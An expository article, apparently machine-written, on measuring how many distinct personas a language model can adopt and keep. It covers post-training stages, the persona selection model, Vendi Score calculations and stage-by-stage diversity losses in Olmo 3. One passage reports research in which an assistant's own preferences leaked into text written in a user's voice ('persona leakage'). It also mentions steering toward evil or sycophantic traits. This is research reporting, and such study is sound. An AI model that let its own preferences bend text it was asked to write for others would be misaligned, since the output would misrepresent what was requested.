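# Measuring how many different personas a language model can adopt and keep

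## What a persona is and what gets counted

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Because the text has many authors, the network learns many ways of writing and can continue a sermon, a police report or a forum argument. A *persona* is the character a model speaks as, with its voice, beliefs, values and traits, as distinct from the model itself. *Persona range* is the number of distinct personas that one *checkpoint* (a version of a model saved at one point in its training) can adopt and keep when a prompt asks for them. It matters most to people who use a model to stand in for a population. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions researchers who use machine-written respondents to pilot surveys, replicate experiments and fill social simulations. If those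 respondents have different job titles but otherwise answer as the same person, the results are worth very little.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a persona. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) remark that nobody has yet defined the term precisely for language models, and they use it for a disposition such as "evil" or "humorous". Zhou and colleagues use it for a kind of person, such as someone with a high tolerance for risk. Other experiments use short biographies or fictional villains. A count of personas therefore means little unless we know which of these the experimenters counted.

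### From many voices to one assistant

A *base model* is a model that has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and an assistant respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, answered in two sentences and stopped. The base model continued as a web page might because nothing in the prompt marked it as a question with a helpful party replying. Users can make a base model speak as a particular person by writing the opening of a document in which that person is speaking. They can even get a passable assistant if the document opens with several conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully.

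*Post-training* makes that assistant the default. It usually combines several methods.

Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next piece of text, but on examples of good replies to requests. This teaches it the question-and-answer format, and afterward, in Lambert's words, the model answers with "a more defined, assistant persona".

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more whole replies to the same request, and their choices train a second network, the reward model, to score any reply. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and many later developers followed the same procedure. When an AI system makes the comparisons, the method is called RLAIF.

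Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple loss on pairs of replies can train the model. The loss raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the model's starting point. RLHF, RLAIF and DPO together make up *preference training*.

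*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that replaces the reward model with a program that checks the reply, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the known result. Such a check does not directly reward or penalize voice or opinion, though it can still narrow the ways a model solves a problem.

Most developers release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models used repeatedly in experiments on this subject. Outsiders can therefore test at which stage a change occurs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model and three lines trained from it. Two go through fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. The third applies reinforcement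 learning directly to the base model.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives one account of what these stages do to all the other voices. It compares a base model to an author who has to keep track of what each character wants and believes in order to write the next line. On this view, the comparison still holds after post-training, which refines one character, the Assistant, that users then mostly talk to. The version posted to a discussion forum as *the persona selection model* puts the idea in terms of probability. Pretraining yields a distribution over personas, and each training example is evidence about which of them the Assistant is. An example in which the Assistant replies rudely makes rude Assistants more probable and polite ones less. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and chance both affect which version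 of the Assistant a user meets.

A fair amount of evidence supports the account. Features that researchers find inside base models mostly carry over to the post-trained versions, and the features active when the Assistant is sycophantic or sarcastic are also active on human characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues do not claim that a model always stays in character. For example, some assistants asked to repeat one word many times eventually lapse into text that resembles their training data. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains.

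One experiment by Marks and colleagues bears directly on persona range. They wrote a message in the user's voice that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, then had the model continue the message from the point where the coin lands. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model stayed near even odds across many variants. The Assistant's preferences had influenced text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues offer "persona leakage" as one possible explanation, meaning that post-training may strengthen the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, perhaps including its other personas. If so, a post-trained model could still play a hundred characters on request, but all of them would have shifted somewhat towards the Assistant's traits.

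Post-training could change which persona a model adopts by default, or it could damage the model's ability to produce the others. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, draw this distinction for models fine-tuned on harmful data, but it also applies to ordinary post-training. The persona selection model predicts a large change in the default persona but makes no firm prediction about the others, so the effect on them needs to be measured.

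### Four questions inside "how many"

"How many personas can this checkpoint adopt?" sounds like one question and contains at least four.

*Adoption* is whether the model takes on the requested persona. A model asked to be a pirate may refuse, or reply that it is an AI and then talk about piracy. *Retention* is whether the persona lasts over further turns, repeated questions or pressure to drop it. A model can introduce itself as Lord Voldemort and still admit to being a language model as soon as someone asks it to step out of character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this gap in *Personascope*. *Distinctness* is whether different personas give different answers. A model might adopt and keep every persona on a list but recommend the same compromise in each, changing only its style of speech. *Variety within a single persona* is how much its answers differ when the same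 question is repeated.

A model's answers to a repeated question differ because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

It is easy to mix up distinctness with variety inside one persona, and a small invented example helps. Suppose a retired sergeant and an art student each rate the statement "Rules matter even when nobody is watching" from 0 (disagree) to 5 (agree), three times each, on four checkpoints. The spread of all six ratings, as the sum of squared distances from their overall mean, splits exactly into a part between the personas and a part within them:

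$$\sum_{p,i}(x_{pi}-\bar{x})^2 \;=\; 3\sum_p(\bar{x}_p-\bar{x})^2 \;+\; \sum_{p,i}(x_{pi}-\bar{x}_p)^2$$

Here $x_{pi}$ is the *i*-th rating by persona *p*, $\bar{x}_p$ is that persona's mean and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all six.

| Checkpoint | Sergeant | Student | Total spread | Between personas | Within personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 4 | 0, 2, 1 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
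| C | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| D | 5, 0, 4 | 4, 0, 5 | 28 | 0 | 28 |

Checkpoint D has the widest spread of ratings but effectively no personas, since the sergeant and the student give the same answers on average and both answer erratically. B has less total variety than A, but its two characters are just as far apart as A's. Pooling the six ratings would therefore rank D first and count the move from A to B as a loss of range.

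Whether variation within a persona is good or bad depends on the task. It looks incoherent when a person rates the same moral statement 5 and then 0, but a novelist needs it to write different stories.

### How researchers measure it

Most experiments follow a common procedure, which Costa and Vicente's questionnaire study illustrates well. They chose 100 short persona descriptions from a large machine-written collection. They then prompted each checkpoint to answer as each persona, rating 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values ten times each at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 ratings per checkpoint. Because the answers were already numbers, they could summarize them directly in two figures, one for how far the personas' average answers differ and another for how steady each persona's answers are across the ten repetitions.

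Each step can bias the result. The choice of personas limits what an experiment can find, because a list of 100 American professionals cannot show whether a model can play a medieval monk. Temperature directly affects measured steadiness, so steadiness is hard to compare between studies that sampled at different temperatures. Prompting is difficult when the comparison includes a base model, because assistants follow a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) but base models never learned to. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided this problem by describing a character called Alex in the third person and asking what Alex would do. Zhou and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same half-finished text to complete, with four worked examples at the top. If the base model gets a story and the assistant gets an instruction, some of the difference between them may come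 from the format.

When the answers are free text, researchers have to turn them into numbers, and they have several ways to do it.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a separate network so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embeddings take little compute and work on any text, but they respond to subject matter as well as opinion, so two personas who disagree about immigration may still have similar embeddings because both are writing about immigration. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a similar pattern in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. On value-laden questions, the replies of one post-trained Olmo 3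 model moved much closer together by embedding, while a classifier trained to detect contradiction still labelled them as contradicting one another. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real plurality of views or incoherence.

A classifier or a *judge model*, a language model that grades each reply against a written rubric, gives labels instead. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a judge in *The Assistant Axis* to sort replies into full, partial and no role-play. Such labels work well for measuring adoption and retention. They are less useful for measuring distinctness, since a hundred replies can all be labelled "in character" and be nearly interchangeable. Judges also make mistakes, so careful researchers compare a sample of the judge's scores with human ratings, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did.

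The last option is to record *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it reads or writes, instead of answers. Costa and Vicente recorded 4,096 activations after each of the 94 layers of one large model for 1,000 personas. Activations can differ between two personas whose written answers are identical. They are evidence about what the network represents, and only indirectly about the answers a user would get.

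The summary may be an average distance between personas, the share of real people's answers that the personas cover, or an *effective number*. An effective number is how many equally common, fully distinct items would give the same diversity as the sample.

### Variety without a persona prompt, and with one

Much of the evidence that post-training narrows a model comes from ordinary requests with no persona in the prompt. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and found that the effective number of different replies fell from about 3.4 in the Olmo 3 base model to about 1.8 in the finished assistants. It is tempting to read this as a loss of personas. On the persona selection model, though, the chance of a given reply is a weighted sum over characters:

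$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_k P(\text{persona } k \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{reply} \mid \text{question}, \text{persona } k)$$

If post-training shifts nearly all the weight in the first factor to the Assistant, unprompted replies will converge even if the second factor stays the same. Naming a persona in the prompt shifts weight back to that persona. No network literally stores such a list, and leakage from the Assistant would also change the second factor. Still, the formula shows how a checkpoint can lose its unprompted variety but keep much of what it can do on request.

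There is some evidence that this happens. Zhou and colleagues, also working with Olmo 3, measured how far a model's preference between two answers shifts when one attribute of the persona changes. Supervised fine-tuning enlarged the shift in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, although differences by gender shrank in all three kinds of task. Across seven pairs of base and trained checkpoints, the average shift after training was 0.76 to 4.96 times that of the base model, so an increase is not guaranteed. A bigger shift also doesn't necessarily mean more personas, since a model that had only become more emphatic about everything would show one too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that internal directions for four traits, extracted early in Olmo 3's pretraining, still steered the finished assistant when added to its activations, so the directions evidently survive later training.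 It is less certain that a user can bring out these traits just by asking, and the DPO stage in particular weakened the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. Many of its tests show the model how one person has answered earlier questions and ask it to predict that person's next answer. In 76 comparisons across three model families, the post-trained version was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35 and more accurate in only 7. Accuracy did not show this decline on general-knowledge and reasoning tasks in the same format, so the post-trained models had not simply become worse at learning from examples. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models strong expectations that a few examples cannot override. A post-trained model may therefore respond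 readily when told to answer as a devout rural voter, but do worse than its base model at answering as a real voter whose last twenty survey responses are in the prompt.

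## Counting distinct personas with the Vendi Score

Ecologists used effective numbers to measure species diversity long before anyone used them to count a language model's personas. A forest with ten equally common tree species has an effective number of ten. If one species makes up nearly all the trees, the effective number is close to one, even if all ten species are present. The effective number is usually calculated by raising $e$ to the power of the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is each species' share of the trees. The entropy is larger when the shares are more even. Ten equal shares have an entropy of $\log 10$, which gives an effective number of $e^{\log 10} = 10$.

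*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) introduced a measure of diversity based on how similar the items in a sample are to one another, so a model's replies don't have to be sorted into categories first. The name comes from "von Neumann diversity", after an entropy in quantum physics that has the same form. To use the score on personas, an experimenter has to supply the replies and a rule that assigns each pair a similarity, with 1 for identical replies and 0 for replies with nothing in common. The rule is usually the cosine between their embeddings.

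### From similarities to a count

The calculation for $n$ replies starts with an $n \times n$ table, $K$, of the similarity between each pair of replies. Every entry on the diagonal is 1, because each reply is identical to itself. Dividing the table by $n$ makes the diagonal add up to 1.

The next step is to find the *eigenvalues* of $K/n$. With cosine similarity they have a fairly simple meaning. Picture each reply as an arrow of length one that points in the direction of its embedding. Find the single direction that the arrows, taken together, follow most closely, and record what share of their total squared length lies along it. Then find the best direction at right angles to the first, record its share, and carry on until nothing is left. These shares are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species'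 shares in the ecologists' formula:

$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is 1 when all the replies are identical and $n$ when no two have anything in common. Four small cases show what happens in between.

| Replies | Similarity of each pair | Eigenvalues of $K/n$ | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 within two identical pairs, 0 across them | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
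| 4 | 0.9 | 0.925, then 0.025 three times | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625, then 0.125 three times | 2.93 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505, then 0.005 ninety-nine times | 19.4 |

With two identical pairs, the four arrows point along only two directions. Each direction accounts for half the total, so the score is 2. In the other rows, every pair has the same similarity $s$. The direction common to all the replies then has a share of $(1+(n-1)s)/n$, and the rest is split evenly among the other $n-1$ directions. For four replies with a similarity of 0.9, the common direction has 92.5% of the total, and the score is about 1.4.

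### Sample size and embedding model

The replies in the last two rows of the table are equally similar to one another, but one score is more than six times the other only because it was computed from more replies. At a similarity of 0.5, collecting four times as many replies roughly doubles the score, so two experiments may report scores of 19 and 3 for equally varied models.

With cosine similarity, the score eventually stops growing as samples are added, because they cannot spread over more directions than the embedding has dimensions. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, tested this on photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings and found that the score had nearly levelled off by 5,000 samples. With a Gaussian similarity function, which has no such limit, the score was still rising at 20,000. An experiment with one reply from each of 100 personas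 has far fewer samples than either of these tests.

Dividing the score by the number of replies does not solve the problem, because it turns 2.93 and 19.4 into 0.73 and 0.19, which makes the larger sample look less varied. It is better to draw many random samples of equal size and average their scores, a method ecologists call rarefaction. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used it on long conversations between language models, averaging the score over 200 equal-sized draws for the early and late parts of each conversation. Divided by the number of items, the score fell from 0.716 in the early parts to 0.696 in the late parts. A change that small would be impossible to interpret if one part had contributed more text than the other.

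The embedding model matters about as much. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) scored the same sets of five replies with five different embedding models. Replies to plain prompts scored 2.54 out of a possible 5 with one model and 1.66 with another. The ranking of the six prompting methods hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. Comparisons made with one embedding model are therefore fairly safe, but a score means little unless the embedding model is named. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model.

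### Orders of the score

Ecologists have a whole family of effective numbers, the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the Vendi Score in the same way. The score of order $q$ is

$$\text{VS}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

and the ordinary score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Order 0 simply counts the eigenvalues above zero. At the other end, order infinity is $1/\lambda_1$, one over the largest eigenvalue, and ignores the rest.

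Two invented samples of 100 replies show the effect of the choice. In the first, 97 replies are identical, and the other three come from three characters who have nothing in common with each other or with the rest. The second is the earlier sample, in which every pair of replies has a similarity of 0.5.

| Order $q$ | 97 identical replies and 3 unique ones | Every pair at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 |
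| 0.5 | 1.65 | 59.5 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 3.88 |
| Infinity | 1.03 | 1.98 |

Low orders pick up the three rare characters, which barely affect the ordinary score. But they also count every small difference between replies, as the last column shows. Pasarkar and Dieng found the same problem with a simulated molecule that spends about 1% of its time in an unusual shape. Removing that shape from the sample clearly changed the score at orders 0.5 and 1. At order 0.1 the molecule's ordinary small movements masked the change, and at order infinity the shape was too rare to affect the score.

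High orders are the most useful for finding duplicates. If 40 of 100 personas give word for word the same reply, the largest eigenvalue is at least 0.4, and the order-infinity score cannot exceed 2.5, no matter how varied the other 60 are. For a persona experiment, it seems sensible to report both a low-order and a high-order score. A large gap between them means that the replies include a few big clusters and a long tail of rarer or slightly different replies.

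Order 2 deserves a closer look because it turns up under other names. Setting $q=2$ makes the exponent $-1$, so

$$\text{VS}_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If replies are identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the sample, and the order-2 Vendi Score equals the inverse Simpson index from ecology. That index is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and the sum is the chance that two random draws belong to the same species. The participation ratio, which researchers use to count the directions in which a network's activations vary, has the same form, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, but uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix instead of those of $K/n$.

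The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared similarity across all entries of $K$, so computing the order-2 score doesn't require finding the eigenvalues. The order-2 score is also much steadier as the sample grows. If every pair of replies has a similarity of 0.5, the score is 2.29 for four replies and 3.88 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 4. Ospanov and Farnia proved that the order-2 score converges for any similarity function that gives each item a similarity of 1 with itself, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

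### Comparison with mean pairwise distance

A simpler measure is the mean distance between all pairs of replies, where distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity. Many researchers use it, but it discards how the similarities are arranged, so it cannot distinguish four loosely related characters from two characters who each appear twice. For the two identical pairs in the first table, two of the six possible pairings have distance 0 and four have distance 1, which gives a mean of 0.67. Four replies that all have a similarity of one third to each other have the same mean distance, but their Vendi Score is 3.46, compared with 2 for the two identical pairs.

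Friedman and Dieng found that average distance can hide duplication in software that proposes new molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average distance but last by Vendi Score, because it produced widely separated clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The average also flattens out as variety grows. For two, four and eight equal and unrelated groups, their version of the average, which includes each item's zero distance to itself, is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi Score is 2, 4 and 8. Agreement between the two measures is weak evidence when both are computed from the same embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues make this point about their own Olmo 3 results, where both measures use the same table of similarities.

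*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of diversity measures. Su and colleagues built series of datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one thing changed: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were. They then tested whether 21 measures put the datasets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but its average rank correlation with the true order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. The ordinary Vendi Score reached 0.77 on those sentences. Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance. For general use, they recommend Graph Entropy, which reached 0.88 on the same sentences, with Vendi second. Averaged over all the measures, scores were lowest when the datasets differed in how far apart the categories were,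 which is a limitation for measuring how different two personas are.

Comparisons with human judgement are encouraging but limited. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi Score matched the majority judgement of human annotators about which sets of research proposals were more diverse 87% of the time, more often than the other automatic measures did. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* reports 88% agreement on 40 questions. But the annotators preferred the same method on 35 of those questions, so always choosing that method would have matched their judgements just as often.

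The Vendi Score can also fall when points move further apart. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) moved one of three points on a circle further from both of the others, and the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. Part of the reason is that two arrows pointing in opposite directions lie along the same line, which the calculation counts once. That is not the whole reason, because *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) gives a similar counterexample with a similarity function that never goes below zero. The order-2 score has a related flaw. In another of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, replacing a point with a copy of its neighbour raises it from 1.76 to 1.79. They showed that mean distance is a worse measure, because for 16 points in a square it is highest when four sit on each corner and the middle is empty. The drop in the Vendi example is just over 1%, so the flaw probably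 does not undermine a threefold difference between checkpoints, but a difference of 1% or 2% is too small to support a conclusion.

### What goes wrong with personas

The Vendi Score measures only how much replies differ, and they can differ for reasons unrelated to the persona.

Randomness is the most serious of these. A checkpoint that ignores 100 persona prompts and answers all of them as the same Assistant has only one persona. But if the temperature is high enough that any two replies have a similarity of 0.5, its Vendi Score is 19.4. The experimenter can reduce this error by collecting ten replies to each prompt, averaging their embeddings and comparing the averages. If the random parts of the replies are independent, most of the randomness cancels. The similarity between prompts rises to about 0.91 and the score falls to about 2.0, which is still twice the true number.

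Another option is to compare the personas' whole collections of replies. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) did something similar for simulated agents that learn to move around a flat space. It used eight skills as the items in the sample, represented each by five runs, and measured the similarity between two skills by how much their runs overlapped. Eight untrained skills had an effective number of 2.6, and eight trained to be distinguishable had 7.6. Applied to personas, this method would count two characters as one if their replies were spread over the same range, however wide that range was.

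Differences in wording can also create spurious variety. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions that different people had written for the same photograph. The average was 4.88 out of 5, because they measured similarity by shared words and short phrases, and people describe the same scene in different words. A pirate and a judge who give identical advice could look just as distinct. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the experimenter wants to count. Voice is part of a persona, so an embedding that responds to style may suit a study of voices, but a study of beliefs needs one that responds to meaning. When Su and colleagues tried a style embedding, their measures could no longer track changes in subject matter. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) includes a check that doesn't use embeddings. It groups replies that mean the same thing and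 then computes the entropy of the groups.

Mixing replies to different questions can also inflate the score, because the replies differ in subject matter. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) avoids this by computing the score for each question separately and then averaging. The same precaution makes sense when measuring personas, since an answer about pensions will differ from one about football even when the same persona gives both.

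Refusals and nonsense can also pass for variety. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise gets a high score, and they advise using the measure alongside a separate check on quality. They also prove a rule that shows how large the effect can be. When a sample consists of groups with nothing in common, its Vendi Score is

$$\exp\big(H(p_1,\dots,p_m)\big)\prod_j \text{VS}_j^{\,p_j}$$

where $p_j$ is each group's share of the sample, $\text{VS}_j$ is its own score and $H$ is the entropy of the shares. Suppose the replies that stay in character score 12 but make up only 80% of a sample of 1,000, and the other 200 replies are all the same refusal. The combined score is 12.04. A fifth of the personas have failed and the number has barely moved. If those 200 replies are gibberish instead, each unlike all the others, the score is about 35.

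For this reason, adoption has to be measured first. A judge model or a person should label which replies are in character, and only those should go into the calculation. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the score agreed with human judgement on proposals that annotators had already confirmed to be coherent, plausible and on topic, so this agreement is little evidence of how the score behaves on unfiltered replies.

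Even after filtering, a score needs a baseline from the same number of replies to the same question, at the same temperature, with no persona in the prompt. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on open-ended questions with a version of Google's Gemma 4, using 50 replies per question. The Vendi Score was 1.39 with no persona, 2.17 with personas drawn at random from a large collection, and 2.81 with personas that an algorithm had rewritten to be as different from one another as possible. Almost all the replies in each condition were valid answers. The paper also reports the average distance between replies from different personas minus the average distance between replies from the same persona, which was 0.068 for the random personas and 0.126 for the rewritten ones. The subtraction is needed because personas that only made the model more erratic could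 also have raised the Vendi Score.

### An invented example with 1,000 prompts

In a made-up example, an experimenter gives a checkpoint 1,000 persona prompts and holds a twenty-turn conversation with each. A judge model finds that the checkpoint adopted 800 of the personas and was still in character for 500 of those at the end. The experimenter then asks each of those 500 personas the same question, and their replies have a Vendi Score of 12. The score is 4 for 500 replies to the same question at the end of similar conversations with no persona prompt.

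The checkpoint succeeded on 800 of the 1,000 descriptions in this list, or 80%. This does not mean that it has 800 distinct personas, since many of the descriptions may produce the same character with a different job title.

Of all the prompts, 500 led to a persona that lasted twenty turns of this kind of conversation. That is half of the total, or 62.5% of the prompts whose persona the model adopted. Far fewer personas might last if the user kept insisting that the character admit to being an AI.

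The score of 12 means that the 500 replies are as varied as 12 equally common replies with nothing in common. The replies may not fall into 12 distinct characters, however. Twelve unrelated groups of about 42 identical replies would give this score, but so would 500 variations on one character, with a similarity of about 0.7 between any two replies. A histogram of the pairwise similarities would distinguish the two cases, as would the order-infinity score, which is 12 for the first and about 1.4 for the second. The score also doesn't show whether the personas resemble any real population. Measuring that coverage requires real people's answers for comparison.

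The checkpoint's baseline score of 4 comes from randomness and varied wording alone. Persona prompts tripled the effective number of replies to 12. The difference of eight is not a count of extra personas, because the baseline replies are not four characters that also appear among the 12. Part of the increase may be superficial, for example if each character mentions its own job before giving the same answer.

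Suppose the experimenter tests a later checkpoint, and it holds only 300 personas, with a score of 11. To compare the two checkpoints, the experimenter should draw 300 of the first checkpoint's 500 replies at random, many times, and average the scores. If the average is below 11, which could easily happen, the later checkpoint keeps fewer personas, but they are more varied than an equal number from the earlier one.

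## Where Olmo 3 loses output diversity during post-training

A model's replies can become more alike in two ways. Its replies to one prompt can converge, or it can settle into a single manner of writing whatever the prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the two separately. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then compared it with a version that had also gone through RLHF. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. If $D$ is any measure of diversity and $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th summary of post $i$, the two quantities are

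$$D_{\text{per prompt}} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,16}) \qquad D_{\text{across prompts}} = D(y_{1,1},\,y_{2,1},\dots,y_{500,1})$$

RLHF greatly lowered per-prompt diversity, whether $D$ counted distinct word sequences or averaged the distances between embeddings. The drop across prompts was much smaller. Diversity measured with a contradiction classifier did not differ meaningfully in either case. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model. This did not lower diversity across prompts on the word and embedding measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain the drop.

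*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same per-prompt drop in newer models. With Gemma-2B, RLHF cut the share of distinct word sequences in ten summaries of one post from 0.40 to 0.21 and raised the summaries' average similarity from 0.54 to 0.70. Adding a reward for text that a small predictor network predicted poorly partly reversed both changes, to 0.28 and 0.67.

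Both experiments start from a fine-tuned model, so they cannot show how much variety was lost before RLHF began. Finding that out requires measuring variety in the base model and after every later training stage.

### Losses at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues do this for 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters. One is the base model. Six come from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct line, which answers directly, with one checkpoint for each of the three training stages in each line. The other six are RL-Zero models, which were post-trained with reinforcement learning alone.

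The 15 tasks include summarization, programming, mathematics, general instruction following, story writing and conversations about contested topics. Most have about 500 prompts. The researchers sampled 16 replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written-out reasoning before measuring the diversity of the answers. They used the same three kinds of measure as Kirk and colleagues and added the Vendi Score.

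The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Temperature does not explain losses of this size. Lowering the base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its embedding distance by only 11% on average.

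Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had only 38% of the original variety left, and a second round of fine-tuning on different data brought it back up to 62%. A later stage can therefore partly restore variety that an earlier one removed, although Karouzos and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a narrowed model.

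The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety (93%) largely because they still behaved like the base model on most tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories about as highly as the base model's.

The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective replies to about 1.8 on average, but the size of the drop and the stage at which it happened varied widely between tasks.

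| Task | Base | Instruct after fine-tuning | Instruct, finished | Think, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

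Of these tasks, stories and contested topics are the closest to persona prompts, and on both, most of the loss in diversity came before preference training. In the Instruct line, fine-tuning reduced embedding distance on contested topics by 65%, and DPO reduced it by a further 11%. For stories, the reductions were 49% and 9%. DPO's large average effect comes mostly from other tasks, such as predicting a program's output (63%), summarizing news articles (53%) and answering questions that invite a common misconception (48%). So preference training, which is often blamed for the sameness of assistants, is only part of the explanation in this model family.

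The Alpaca row shows why more than one measure is useful. Think's embedding distance on that task was less than half the base model's, but its effective number was only slightly lower, at 2.0 compared with 2.2. Sixteen replies spread evenly at the base model's average distance would have an effective number of about 4, so the base model's replies to these prompts probably fell into a couple of tight groups.

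### Varied wording, similar meaning

Counting distinct phrases would have led to the opposite conclusion about stories. Think's stories scored far higher than the base model's on that measure (0.80 against 0.23), while the distance between story embeddings fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think. Other open-ended tasks followed the same pattern. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that post-trained models use a wide vocabulary to tell much the same story. That is probably right, but base models also tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, and repetitive stories contain few distinct phrases. Part of the rise in the phrase count may simply be due to the later models repeating themselves less.

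Post-training did make the stories better. A judge model preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This is an improvement for a user who wants one good story, but 16 stories from the finished models have only about as much variety as two or three completely different ones.

On contested topics, the Think and Instruct lines differ in their contradiction classifier scores. A score of 0 means all the replies imply one another, 1 means they are neutral, and higher values mean they conflict. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still conflicted after their embeddings had moved close together. Instruct's answers had converged both in embedding and in what they asserted.

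### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Some of the lost diversity was undesirable because it came from wrong answers. A model that gets a sum wrong in five different ways looks more diverse than one that gets it right every time. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance both among all replies to a prompt and among only the correct ones.

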